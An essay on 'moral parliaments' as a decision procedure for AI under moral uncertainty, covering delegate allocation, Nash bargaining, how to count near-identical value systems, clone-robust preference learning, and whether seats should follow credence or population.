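# Moral Parliaments for AI: Counting Value Systems, Allocating Seats and Strategic Misreporting

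## What a moral parliament is and what it is meant to prevent

A moral parliament is a decision procedure in which delegates for different value systems bargain and vote, and an agent acts on the result. A value system here means any complete view about what is better or worse, whether a moral theory such as utilitarianism, one person's values, or a group's values. Philosophers at Oxford first proposed the procedure for a single person who cannot tell which moral theory is correct. AI safety researchers later took it up as a possible objective for a powerful AI, because an AI that served only one value system could bring about a world that almost everyone else would find terrible.

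### Acting when values disagree

Philosophers call uncertainty about moral questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong, moral uncertainty. The methods for deciding what to do under it are less settled than those for factual uncertainty, where a person can, for example, weigh the chance of rain against the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. Philosophers describe moral uncertainty in terms of credences, which are the probabilities a person assigns to moral theories being correct.

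*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates the problem with a diner called Kira, who spreads her credence over four views. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry.

| View | Kira's credence | Permissible meals |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of many animals counts, pigs included, but that of clams is negligible | 30% | Linguine with clams |
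| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always forbidden | 20% | Linguine or lentil curry |

She would choose a different dinner under each of three established rules. If she follows the single theory she finds most likely, she eats the pork pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. If she picks the meal most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she scores every option on every theory, weights the scores by her credence in each theory, and picks the option with the highest average. Newberry and Ord think this would plausibly lead her to the lentil curry, since a slaughtered animal or a broken prohibition probably matters far more than a slightly duller meal.

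Only the last of the three rules takes the stakes into account, and it has the most support among philosophers, but it has two well-known problems. First, it needs a common scale for comparing, say, breaking an absolute rule with losing some welfare, and no such scale is widely accepted. Second, it is prone to fanaticism. A theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a human could dominate Kira's whole life, even if she gave it very little credence, because the stakes it implies are so large. The parliament is an attempt to keep some sensitivity to stakes while fixing each theory's power by its credence alone.

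### Delegates, a negotiation and a pretended lottery

Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea in a paragraph of *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about joint work with the philosopher Toby Ord. Newberry and Ord worked out the details twelve years later. Their preferred version works as follows.

1. The agent gives each theory delegates in proportion to its credence. Kira's parliament has 100 of them: 40, 30, 10 and 20.
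2. The agent puts one or more motions to the parliament, each with a set of options.
3. The delegates negotiate. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, put forward a new option, or agree to back a compromise.
4. Each delegate casts one vote per motion, in the belief that a lottery will settle the matter. Under this rule, proportional chances voting, an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.
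5. The agent holds no lottery. It counts the votes and takes the option that has the most.

The mismatch between the last two steps is deliberate. If the delegates expected the largest bloc to win outright, 51 delegates from one theory would have no reason to negotiate with the other 49. If they expect a lottery, every vote for an option they strongly oppose raises its chance of being chosen, so even a large majority gains by making concessions to a small minority. But a real lottery would occasionally commit the agent to something that almost every delegate opposed. Pretending there will be a lottery keeps the incentive to negotiate without that risk. This works only if the delegates never find out, which is easy to stipulate when they are imaginary.

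Bostrom gives the example of a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, and 90% in moral egoism, the view that one should serve one's own interests. He expects the parliament to let this person live mostly selfishly, with some concessions on the issues that matter most to utilitarians. The person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and spend the rest on themselves.

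To illustrate the deal with invented numbers, suppose the 90 egoist delegates score keeping the whole income at 1 and giving it all away at 0, and the 10 utilitarian delegates do the reverse. Without a deal, the lottery the delegates expect is worth 0.9 to the egoists and 0.1 to the utilitarians. The last 15% of an income buys little extra comfort, so the egoists might score a proposal to donate 15% at 0.95, while the utilitarians score it at 0.15. Both groups prefer this to the lottery, so all 100 delegates vote for it. If the talks had failed, the agent would have counted 90 votes against 10 and donated nothing.

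The bargain depends on the egoists' diminishing returns from money. If both sides had held linear values, with each extra unit of money worth as much as the last, a 15% donation would have lowered the egoists' utility by exactly 0.15. No donation would then have been better than the lottery for both sides, because the egoists would have refused anything above 10% and the utilitarians anything below it.

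Compromise can also come from trade across issues. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe an agent, Jenny, with even credence in utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. She must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving a million dollars to the homeless and giving it to efforts to reduce extinction risk. Under utilitarianism, the choice about money matters a great deal and the choice about killing only slightly, while under common-sense morality the reverse is true. Letting two die and funding extinction work scores +9 under both theories. Deciding each question by a separate coin toss has an expected score of 0 under both.

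The outcome depends heavily on which decisions the parliament considers together. When delegates vote on a single yes-or-no question, they have nothing to trade. One commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online thread that tried to formalise the idea, pointed out that a theory with a bare majority and a trivial preference then beats a theory for which the same choice is momentous. Newberry and Ord accept a version of this problem, in which narrow motions can produce a sequence of decisions that every theory considers worse than some other sequence. A single motion covering every choice in a lifetime would avoid this but is far too complicated to use, so they rely on common sense about when to convene the parliament.

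Newberry and Ord think lentil curry is the most likely choice for Kira's dinner, since no delegate strongly objects to it and 60 strongly object to the pork pie, but they admit that the example leaves too much unspecified to have a strict solution. Bostrom acknowledged similar gaps in the original proposal. In a comment that the thread reproduces, he noted that he and Ord wanted to rule out blackmail among the delegates but had not specified how, had no rule for setting the agenda, and were "far from a complete formal model".

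### Why averaging tends toward extremes

Newberry and Ord's most distinctive argument for the parliament is geometric. It uses a graph with one theory's scores on the first axis and a second theory's scores on the other. Option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option B scores the reverse, and option C gets the same middling score on both. Under maximising expected choiceworthiness, equally good points lie on a straight line, because a weighted average is linear. The line's slope depends on the credences in the two theories and on the exchange rate between their scales. The recommended option is the first one the line touches as it slides from the far top right toward the origin, which is usually A or B.

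Suppose C scores 0.55 with both theories. The agent then chooses C only if the weight on the first theory is between 0.45 and 0.55, and otherwise chooses A or B. If C scores 0.45 with both, it falls below the segment joining A and B, so the agent doesn't choose it at any weight.

For options below the segment, this is less damaging than it looks. A fair coin toss between A and B gives each theory an expected score of 0.5, which beats 0.45, so a defender of averaging can reply that both theories should prefer the coin toss. Delegates who expect a proportional lottery and care only about expected scores would reject C for the same reason. Newberry and Ord rely on an intuition that the coin toss doesn't satisfy, because it always produces an outcome that one of the theories finds barely conscionable.

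The case for the parliament is stronger when C lies above the segment, and it depends on the exchange rate between the two theories' scores. If C scores 0.7 with both theories and the agent gives them equal credence, averaging the scores selects C. But if the second theory's scores are multiplied by ten, as might happen if its adherents regard everything as a matter of life and death, B's average rises to 5 and C's only to 3.85, so the agent chooses the extreme option, B. The multiplication doesn't affect the parliament, because the second theory still has half the delegates, both sides still expect half of what they want from the lottery, and both still do better with C.

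### The Nash bargaining solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined talks with a formula. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the option *x* that maximises

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(u_i(x)-d_i\bigr)^{p_i}$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is theory $i$'s score for the option and $p_i$ is its weight, in this setting the agent's credence. The term $d_i$ is the score that theory $i$ receives if there is no agreement. Together the $d_i$ make up the disagreement point, and the formula considers only options that leave no theory below it. (What "no agreement" means for theories inside one head is unclear, and the answer can change the result.)

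Because the formula multiplies the gains, an option that gives one theory no gain has a product of zero, however much the others gain. Multiplying one theory's scores and its disagreement value by ten multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change and the theories don't need a common scale. Splitting one theory's credence among identical copies of it also leaves the ranking unchanged, because exponents on the same base add up. This property is called clone independence.

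Take an agent with a fixed charitable budget, 90% credence in a theory on which poverty relief does far more good, and 10% in a theory on which animal welfare does. Both theories value money linearly, and each gets 0 without agreement. If the agent spends a share *x* on poverty relief, the product is

$$x^{0.9}(1-x)^{0.1}$$

Setting the derivative of the product's logarithm to zero gives $0.9/x = 0.1/(1-x)$, so $x = 0.9$ and the budget divides in proportion to credence. The product is about 0.72 at a share of 90%, about 0.63 at 99%, and zero at 100%. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would put the whole budget on one cause unless the two had equal expected choiceworthiness. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a variant in which each theory's representative starts with a share of the agent's resources in proportion to credence and bargains from there.

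Many people feel drawn to splitting a donation in such a case. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that, with linear values, the formula is indifferent between dividing the budget 90 to 10 and staking all of it on a draw with a 90% chance for poverty relief and a 10% chance for animals, because each theory's expected score is the same either way. Few people who want to split would be as happy with the draw, so the appeal of splitting does not clearly support the formula. Partly for this reason, the 2019 version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively ranks the bargaining approach below at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The later version leaves the question open.

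### Utilitronium and the hope for AI

Choosing an extreme over a split makes a modest difference when one person is donating, but when an AI has the power to reshape the world, that choice could decide what the whole future contains. An extreme endpoint is an outcome that is best or nearly best for one value system and terrible or empty for others. The standard example is utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much welfare per unit as possible. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on utilitronium also describes a "utilitronium shockwave", the conversion of all matter in the universe at close to the speed of light. Bostrom imagines that an AI with hedonism as its final goal might run digital minds in states of euphoria and leave out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require. A strict hedonist might regard that as the best possible world, but it would be close to worthless to anyone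 who cares about friendship, knowledge or the survival of human beings.

Utilitronium shows why averaging across theories is risky at this scale. Its value grows with every additional star system, so a theory that favours it can assign it enormous value, and even modest credence in that theory may then decide the outcome. In a parliament, the theory's influence is limited by its number of seats. Under the Nash formula, if every theory values resources linearly and we use the zero disagreement point used above, a theory with 10% of the weight would get about a tenth of the resources. The realistic hope is therefore to limit utilitronium's share and leave room for much else, not to exclude it entirely.

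*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes an early version of the proposal for AI, in which sub-agents would submit decisions to an internal moral parliament that could ask human stakeholders for help when unsure. The paper also suggests that having many redundant components would make a model harder to game. Hendrycks (2023) gives a fuller account in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, where an AI simulates delegates who deliberate, negotiate and vote, and then follows the outcome. An AI with credences of 40% in utilitarianism, 30% in Kantianism (an ethics of duties, such as never to treat a rational being merely as a means) and 30% in virtue ethics would simulate delegates in those proportions. The utilitarians might want to replace humans with more efficient digital beings, which the Kantians would adamantly oppose. Hendrycks imagines a deal in which the humans stay and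 the AI maximises their wellbeing.

The bargain is appealing, but Hendrycks does not check whether the utilitarian delegates would accept it. With 40% of the seats and the prospect of a lottery, they expect 40% of the value of a converted universe. A flourishing human population on one planet might be worth a tiny fraction of that to them, so they would presumably demand a good deal of distant matter as well. Hendrycks claims only that a parliament, combined with other safeguards, would probably lower the chance of catastrophe, and he says that it guarantees nothing.

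### What the delegates stand for

Hendrycks's account also mixes two importantly different kinds of representation. He introduces the parliament as a group of stakeholders with different values and compares it to legislatures that seat parties according to how many people support them, but then allocates delegates according to how likely each theory is to be true. The textbook section *Moral Uncertainty* also leaves open whether the simulated members represent moral views or stakeholders. A third kind of representation is also possible.

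Delegates may represent moral theories that a single agent finds plausible. Each theory then gets seats according to the agent's credence in it, which lets the agent hedge against its own error. If the agent became certain of one theory, the others would lose their seats, and nobody would have grounds to complain.

Delegates may stand for living people. A person with unusual values still has a claim to a say even if everyone else is sure those values are mistaken, so it is natural to allocate seats by head count. The reason to compromise also changes. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values who compete for power may each expect more from a settlement than from a winner-takes-all fight. This reason applies to actual parties who have alternatives to settling, and such parties can also lie about what they want.

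Delegates may instead represent extrapolated views, the values people would hold if they knew more and had reflected longer. Nobody can observe these views today, so whoever allocates the seats would have to forecast them. A community that now makes up 2% of the population might get 20% of the seats, or none, depending on how the forecaster thinks reflection changes people's values.

A designer must first decide which of the three applies, and then choose a rule of individuation, which determines whether two similar views count as one value system or two. The designer must also allocate seats to each system, based on credences, population or predicted reflection, and choose a voting rule or bargaining formula, with its disagreement point, to turn seats into influence. Learning what the delegates prefer means relying on sources that may gain by misreporting, so the designer must decide how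 much to give up to prevent that. A mistake at any of these stages can give one value system most of the resources, and with them the chance to bring about its own extreme endpoint.

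## Deciding what counts as one value system

Allocating seats requires a list of the value systems that will get them. It isn't obvious how to write that list, because utilitarianism, for example, could be one entry or ten. Philosophers first ran into this problem with a much simpler rule than the parliament, under which a person who is unsure about morality follows the theory they find most likely.

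### Why the favourite theory depends on the list

Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in ethical egoism. This person finds ten varieties of utilitarianism equally plausible, so each gets 9%, which makes egoism their favourite theory. Following it may require them to do something they are 90% sure is wrong, even when they are 90% sure that an alternative is right.

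Under the favourite-theory rule, learning an irrelevant distinction can change what someone should do. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe Sophie, who must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids the killing, so by the rule she should kill. She then learns that what she called utilitarianism covers two slightly different theories, and she gives each of them 30%. Both still favour killing, but the theory that forbids it is now her favourite, so she should refrain, even though nothing she learned bears on the decision.

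Anyone who wants to keep the rule needs a way to tell when two theories are really one. In 2014, the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two theories as one if a person is sure that both will recommend the same thing in every choice that person will ever face, and as separate otherwise. This criterion compares only what the theories recommend, so nobody has to argue about their names or how closely related they are. Sophie's two forms of utilitarianism count as one theory, provided she is sure they will never recommend different things in her life.

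She is unlikely to be sure of that, and MacAskill and Ord build their reply on this. Their character Tracy is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but she doesn't know how much more. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions and 2% in utilitarianism. She must choose between a larger total benefit distributed unequally and a slightly smaller one distributed equally. The equal distribution is better according to all 98 versions. But the versions differ in a few very rare cases, so the criterion counts them as 98 separate theories, and utilitarianism is Tracy's favourite. She should therefore choose the unequal distribution, although she is 98% sure that this is wrong.

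Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that this objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right. That rule has a serious defect, which MacAskill and Ord themselves illustrate with a character who splits her credence almost evenly among three theories. She swaps option A for B, B for C, and C for A′. Each swap is probably right given her credences, yet all three theories rank A′ below A. The second idea is that the 98 versions obviously belong together. In that case, Gustafsson says, there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and a defender of the favourite-theory rule can adopt it.

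The defender would be relying on a principle that nobody has yet written down, which seems a weak position. One candidate, which Gustafsson mentions, is the philosopher Christian Tarsney's proposal to pool all theories that share a common scale of value and follow the most plausible pool. This would unite Tracy's prioritarians, but it might well group the utilitarians with them, since both views measure people's welfare. Gustafsson has given up the favourite-theory rule for a different reason. Suppose someone is split evenly between two theories and knows that a new argument will soon shift them ten percentage points toward one or the other. In his example, always following the current favourite has an expected value of 3.4 according to each theory, while a plan of compromising has 4.

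The criterion would be even more demanding for a powerful AI than for Tracy. An AI that helps shape the long-run future will face choices unlike any people have faced, so it could almost never be certain that two distinct theories will always agree. Nearly every refinement of a theory would then count as a new value system.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids these problems, because ten variants that score the options in the same way, each with a weight of 9%, count the same as one value system with a weight of 90%. A parliament ought to handle such variants at least as well.

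### Ten variants on one ballot

Newberry and Ord claim that the parliament does not depend crucially on what counts as one value system, because the delegates can vote as individuals. If 90 delegates are utilitarians and 10 are egoists, the utilitarians cast 90 votes whether they sit as one party or as ten groups of nine. But they make this claim about varieties of utilitarianism that "all have the same views on this choice", and it fails without that condition.

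Suppose the delegates are voting on which project to fund, and each of the ten utilitarian variants favours a different one. Each of those projects gets 9 votes, and the egoists' option gets 10. The delegates expect a lottery, but the agent instead takes the option with the most votes, so egoism wins, as it did under the favourite-theory rule.

Newberry and Ord would presumably reply that the delegates negotiate before they vote, so the utilitarians would unite behind one project. To see whether they would, suppose each variant scores its own favourite at 1, the favourite of any other variant at *v*, and the egoists' option at 0. If every delegate votes for their own favourite, the delegates of each variant expect the lottery to give them

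$$0.09\times 1+0.81\times v+0.10\times 0=0.09+0.81v$$

If all 90 utilitarians instead back one variant's project, each of the other nine groups expects 0.9*v*. Whenever *v* is below 1, this is less than the 0.09 + 0.81*v* they expect from splitting the vote, so they would refuse. Splitting the vote doesn't reduce the total chance of a utilitarian project, which is 90% either way.

Delegates who knew how the agent really decides would behave very differently. Two of them could switch from one utilitarian group to another, whose project would then win by 11 votes to 10. The pretended lottery protects minorities from a large majority, but here it also keeps a divided majority from noticing that it is about to lose.

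Negotiation works if someone can find a good enough compromise. The utilitarians would all vote for a project that each variant scores above 0.1 + 0.9*v*, because each would prefer a 90% chance of that project to the split vote. With *v* at 0.5, the project needs a score above 0.55, which doesn't sound too hard. With *v* at 0.95, it needs more than 0.955, and there may be no such project. So variants that nearly agree have the least reason to look for a compromise, even though they lose almost everything if egoism wins.

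The variants could also take turns over several motions, with all 90 delegates backing a different variant's favourite each time. If every motion matters equally to every variant, ten turns give each variant an average of 0.09 + 0.81*v*, the same as it expected without a deal. Taking turns helps only if the variants care most about different motions. Finally, the variants could include the egoists in the deal. All 100 delegates would vote for an option that the egoists score above 0.1 and every variant scores above 0.09 + 0.81*v*.

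The agent could instead change how it counts votes. Commenters in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested approval voting, in which each delegate can vote for several options, and an elimination runoff, which drops the least popular option after each vote. In the runoff, the delegates would forget the earlier rounds and believe each time that a single lottery will settle the matter. Egoism can't win the runoff in this example, because if it survives to the last round, it faces one utilitarian project and loses by 90 to 10. Approval voting helps only if the utilitarian delegates approve one another's projects.

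### Exact copies under the Nash formula

In the Nash bargaining solution there are no votes to split. It is also clone-independent, as noted above, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this in one line. Suppose the agent has credence *p* in a theory and divides it between two identical copies, with credences *a* and *b*, where *a* + *b* = *p*. Any option gives both copies the same gain over the disagreement point. If we call that gain *g*, the two copies together contribute

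$$g^{a}\times g^{b}=g^{a+b}=g^{p}$$

Ten identical copies at 9% each contribute a combined factor of $g^{0.90}$, which is what the single theory contributed before. Nothing else in the product has changed, so the same option ranks first.

The proof assumes that the copies have the same disagreement value and that their weights add up to the weight of the original. The standard Nash solution in economics violates the second assumption, because it has no weights and counts each party once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt introduce weights as exponents because they want the agent's credences to matter.

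To see how much the exponents do, take two views with linear values that must share one resource, with nothing for either if they fail to agree. Without weights, the agent gives the first view the share *x* that maximises *x*(1 − *x*), which is 1/2. Now suppose the designer lists the first view ten times. The product becomes

$$x^{10}(1-x)$$

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $10/x = 1/(1-x)$, so $x = 10/11$. The first view now gets about 91% of the resource. In general, *n* copies against one rival get $n/(n+1)$.

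So in a parliament where every listed value system counts once, whoever writes the list has most of the power. If the designer lists utilitarianism once and egoism once, the egoists get half of the resource. If the designer lists ten indistinguishable kinds of utilitarianism, the egoists get a eleventh part, about 9%. (Supporters of a view could also bring this about on purpose, by registering it under several names.)

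One contributor to the same thread first thought the unweighted formula was correct, then noticed that the answer depends on what we multiply over. If we take the product over all 100 delegates rather than the two theories, we get $x^{90}(1-x)^{10}$, which peaks at 0.9, just as it does with exponents of 0.9 and 0.1. The unweighted formula is therefore safe against copies when it runs over a fixed number of seats, but not when it runs over a list of views and each new entry adds a seat.

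### Near-clones

The proof covers only exact copies, and most variants of a moral theory are near-clones, which agree on most but not all choices. How much their differences matter depends partly on the disagreement point. One candidate that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider is the random dictator point, where a lottery picks one value system, with probability equal to its weight, and implements its favourite option. This is the same lottery as the one with ten split utilitarian votes, so each variant's fallback is again 0.09 + 0.81*v*. That is 0.90 if the variants like one another's favourites as much as their own (*v* = 1), but only 0.09 if they find one another's favourites worthless (*v* = 0), even though together they still hold 90 of the 100 seats.

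A low fallback weakens a party in bargaining. Suppose the agent can divide its resources among the egoists, the favourites of the ten variants and a shared project. Every variant scores the shared project at 0.9 per unit of resources, compared with 1 for its own favourite and *v* for anyone else's. All values are linear, and the weights are 0.09 for each variant and 0.10 for the egoists. If *v* is 0 and the shared project gets a share *s*, the Nash product is

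$$(0.9s-0.09)^{0.9}\,(0.9-s)^{0.1}$$

The second factor is what the egoists receive, 1 − *s*, minus their fallback of 0.1. The product peaks at *s* = 0.82, so the egoists get 18% of the resources with 10% of the seats. The same calculation for other values of *v* gives the following results.

| How much each variant values the others' favourites (*v*) | Fallback of each variant | Egoists' share of resources |
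|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.738 | 10.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 13.5% |
| 0 | 0.09 | 18% |

The egoists gain because the utilitarians badly want to avoid the lottery and need the egoists' consent to do so. If the ten variants had first agreed on the shared project among themselves and then negotiated as one party, their fallback would have been 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the egoists would have got only 10%. Counting the variants as ten parties instead of one therefore shifts 8% of all resources to the egoists, even though no one's credences change.

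Real variants of utilitarianism agree about ordinary choices, but this is weak evidence that they agree about extreme ones, so their *v* need not be close to 1. Total utilitarianism, for example, ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, while average utilitarianism ranks them by welfare per individual. When the number of individuals is fixed, the sum is the average multiplied by a constant, so the two theories are exact clones. They would agree about which of two treatments a hospital should buy, assuming that neither treatment affects how many people live.

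If an AI can choose how many beings will exist, total and average utilitarians can disagree sharply. Suppose one possible future has 10²⁰ beings with a welfare of 10 each, and another has 10¹⁰ beings with a welfare of 100 each. Total welfare is 10²¹ in the first and 10¹² in the second, so a total utilitarian would value the second future at a billionth of the first. An average utilitarian would consider the second future ten times better. Someone who had only seen the two theories applied to hospitals would not have expected this disagreement.

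I expect something similar for hedonists and people who think welfare is getting what one wants. In ordinary life, people who get what they want tend to be happier, so policies that do well by one standard usually do well by the other. But a hedonist who could fill a galaxy with minds might choose blissful ones that want nothing, and on the other view those minds might have no welfare. The harder an agent optimises for one measure, the more likely it is to reach outcomes where related measures diverge.

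This supports one feature of Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion, its coverage of every situation the agent might face and not only the usual ones. But the criterion only classifies value systems as the same or different, and the table shows that the degree of difference matters. When variants bargain separately, they lose very little if *v* is 0.8 and a lot if *v* is 0. A designer who wants to group value systems would do better to estimate *v* for the options the AI will have, including the extreme ones.

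### When merging lowers bargaining power

In the last example, the utilitarians would have gained by forming one party. The economist John Harsanyi described the opposite effect, known as the joint-bargaining paradox, in which people can end up worse off by joining together. If three people divide a dollar under the unweighted Nash solution, and all get nothing if they fail to agree, each gets a third. If two of them bargain as one party, that party gets half, so each of the two gets only a quarter.

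A natural explanation is that the pair gave up one of its two voices in the negotiation by merging. Vidal-Puga, in *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions*, builds a model in which people keep their own chances to make proposals after they join a coalition. The paradox then disappears in an example from the earlier literature. One example isn't a general proof, but the result fits what happens when seats act as exponents. If the merged pair keeps two thirds of the weight and receives a share $x$ of the dollar, the product is $x^{2/3}(1-x)^{1/3}$. This peaks at $x = 2/3$, so each member still gets a third of the dollar.

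The paradox and the clone problem come from the same arithmetic. Under the unweighted formula, a view that splits into ten goes from 1/2 to 10/11 of the resource, and ten identical views that merge go from 10/11 back to 1/2. A designer who wants a small parliament might survey many people, sort their answers into five clusters and give each cluster one equal delegate. People who agree with many others would then lose influence by agreeing, and a tiny cluster with unusual values would have as much power as the largest. The designer could avoid this by letting each cluster keep the combined weight of its members.

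### Rounding when seats are few

A related problem is that delegates come in whole numbers. Newberry and Ord assign one delegate per percentage point in the simplest case, and say in a footnote that it isn't clear what a fraction of a delegate would look like. They suggest that if all the credences are rational numbers, one can always multiply them by a common factor to get whole numbers. A credence of 12.5% needs a parliament of 8 delegates or some multiple of 8, and a credence of 0.1% needs a parliament of 1,000.

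A thought experiment can easily use a parliament of 1,000. If an AI has to simulate each delegate as a separate reasoner, however, every seat takes computing time, and a designer might settle for ten. If utilitarianism counts as one value system, it then gets nine seats and egoism gets one. If utilitarianism is split into ten variants at 9% each, every variant is entitled to 0.9 of a seat and egoism to exactly one. Rounding down leaves the variants with no seats and egoism with the only delegate. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives all eleven value systems a seat, which is one seat too many but keeps the balance about right.

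A more careful method gives each system the whole seats it is entitled to, then gives the remaining seats to the systems with the largest fractions left over. Egoism gets its one seat, and nine of the ten utilitarian variants get the rest. The balance between utilitarianism and egoism is now correct, but an arbitrary tie-break leaves one variant with no delegate. This may be harmless if the variants nearly agree on the question at hand, but not if the missing variant is the only one that objects to some extreme outcome.

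The designer could also fill each of the ten seats by a separate random draw, with probabilities equal to the credences. Every value system then gets the right number of seats on average, but any particular parliament can be far off. The egoists have a 35% chance of getting no seat and a 26% chance of getting two or more. The weighted Nash formula avoids this problem because it can use fractional exponents such as 0.09. It may therefore be better to use fractional weights wherever the procedure allows them.

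### Near-duplicates in preference data for AI

AI developers face a version of the clone problem when they train models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their choices to fit a reward function that scores every answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that near-duplicate answers can distort the standard algorithm's scores. The algorithm ranks answers in the same order as their average win rates against all the answers in the dataset, so adding copies of one answer changes the averages of all the others.

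As an invented example, suppose 65% of people prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 70% prefer B to C. If we count each answer as tied with itself, A has an average win rate of 58% and B has 52%. If we then add three lightly reworded copies of C, B's average rises more than A's because B does better against C. B now leads by 61% to 59%, even though nobody has changed their mind about any pair of answers.

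Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted version of the algorithm, which gives less weight to answers that have close neighbours in the dataset. In the example, each of the four versions of C would count for about a quarter, and A would be ahead again. They prove that adding near-duplicates can't change the weighted version's scores by much. They also ran a small experiment with one prompt, in which language models wrote the answers and stood in for the human judges. The added copies affected the standard algorithm much more than the weighted one. A single prompt with simulated judges is weak evidence about real training data, so the proof is the more important result.

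These clones are options that people judge, whereas the ten variants of utilitarianism are closer to voters, so applying the same remedy to delegates without checking where their weight came from would be a mistake. Suppose a designer cut the weight of each variant to a tenth because it has nine near-copies. The utilitarians' combined weight would fall from 90% to 9%, and the egoists, at 10%, would have a majority. Such a discount is right only when copying has created extra weight, as it does on a list where every entry counts once. It would be unfair in a parliament that represents people by head count, because each person should count equally, however many others share their values.

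Comparison data may also be a poor guide to whether two value systems are near-clones. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when people's preferences differ, no algorithm can always recover the population's average scores from pairwise choices, even with only two people, two answers and unlimited data. One reason is that it is hard to tell from choices how strong a strong preference is. In the standard model of how people choose, a person whose scores for two answers differ by 10 picks the higher-scoring one more than 99.99% of the time, and a difference of 1,000 produces almost the same data. *v* measures how strongly a variant prefers its own favourite to someone else's, so a designer can't rely on pooled comparisons to estimate it.

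The weighted algorithm also needs a measure of how similar two answers are, such as the distance between numerical representations of their text. The proof assumes that people's scores change only gradually with that distance, which is reasonable for two phrasings of the same advice. Similarity between answers is a less reasonable test of whether two moral theories are the same, because a total and an average utilitarian could write nearly identical answers to every question about hospitals. To tell them apart, the designer would have to include questions about how many beings should exist.

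## Allocating seats by credence, by population or by extrapolated views

After listing the value systems, a designer has to divide the seats among them. The designer can allocate seats by how likely each view is to be correct, how many people hold it, or how many would hold it if they knew more and had reflected longer.

Like Hendrycks, Szabo and Modgil (2025) mix up credence and population. In *Accounting for Context*, they imagine a population in which half the people judge actions by duties and half by consequences, and they assign each theory a credence of 0.5. But the split only describes people's opinions. Someone who had studied the arguments might think one theory 90% likely to be right, whatever the split. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation from social aggregation and observe that work on value alignment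 tends to rely on social aggregation, often implicitly.

### Whose credences?

The best argument for allocating seats by credence is that influence then follows the evidence. Suppose nine out of ten people think slavery is acceptable. If seats are allocated by population, that view gets 90 of 100 seats. If they are allocated by the credences of an agent who has examined the arguments and is 95% sure that slavery is wrong, it gets 5. Allocating by credence also prevents a view from gaining seats just because its holders have more children or run an expensive advertising campaign, unless the campaign misleads whoever holds the credences.

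Allocating seats by credence also lets new arguments take effect quickly. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that natural selection shaped some of our moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to their truth. Someone who found such an argument convincing would lower their credence in the views that rest on those beliefs, and those views would lose seats at once. If seats were allocated by population, they wouldn't change until the argument had persuaded the public.

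Szabo and Modgil's main example also makes more sense if seats go by credence. A small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts. The utilitarian answer depends on a political forecast that the robot is likely to get wrong, so Szabo and Modgil propose lowering the weight of utilitarianism for the insulin option. That is reasonable if the weight measures how far to trust a theory's advice. If the weight belonged to utilitarian citizens, they would lose part of their say because the robot had a slow processor. (It may be unnecessary in either case, since a competent utilitarian delegate would allow for bad forecasts before voting.)

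Changing the weights option by option can also lead an agent to choose an option that every theory ranks below another. Suppose utilitarianism scores option A at 10 and option B at 9, and a duty-based theory scores them at 2 and 1. If utilitarianism has a weight of 10% for A and 50% for B, and the duty-based theory has the rest, A averages 2.8 and B averages 5, so the agent picks B although both theories prefer A. In a parliament with one fixed set of seats, every delegate would vote for A. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can produce such choices, but they don't think this is necessarily a fault.

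A weakness of allocating seats by credence is that the credences have to belong to someone. This was not a problem in Bostrom's original proposal, because they belonged to the person making the decision. An AI that affects everyone might instead use its developer's credences. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if one person decides which ethics to build into an AI, only that person's values count. A parliament reduces this problem when the developer is unsure, but a developer who is 99% sure of utilitarianism would give it 99 of 100 seats. Asking the AI to form its own credences doesn't remove the problem, since the developer chooses how to train it.

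The developer could defer to experts. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 37% accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, 32% deontology (an ethics of duties) and 31% consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Allocating seats in those proportions would give each view about a third. But consequentialism covers both total and average utilitarians, who can disagree sharply about how many beings should exist. These percentages also count a philosopher who leans slightly toward virtue ethics the same as one who is certain of it, so they are not credences.

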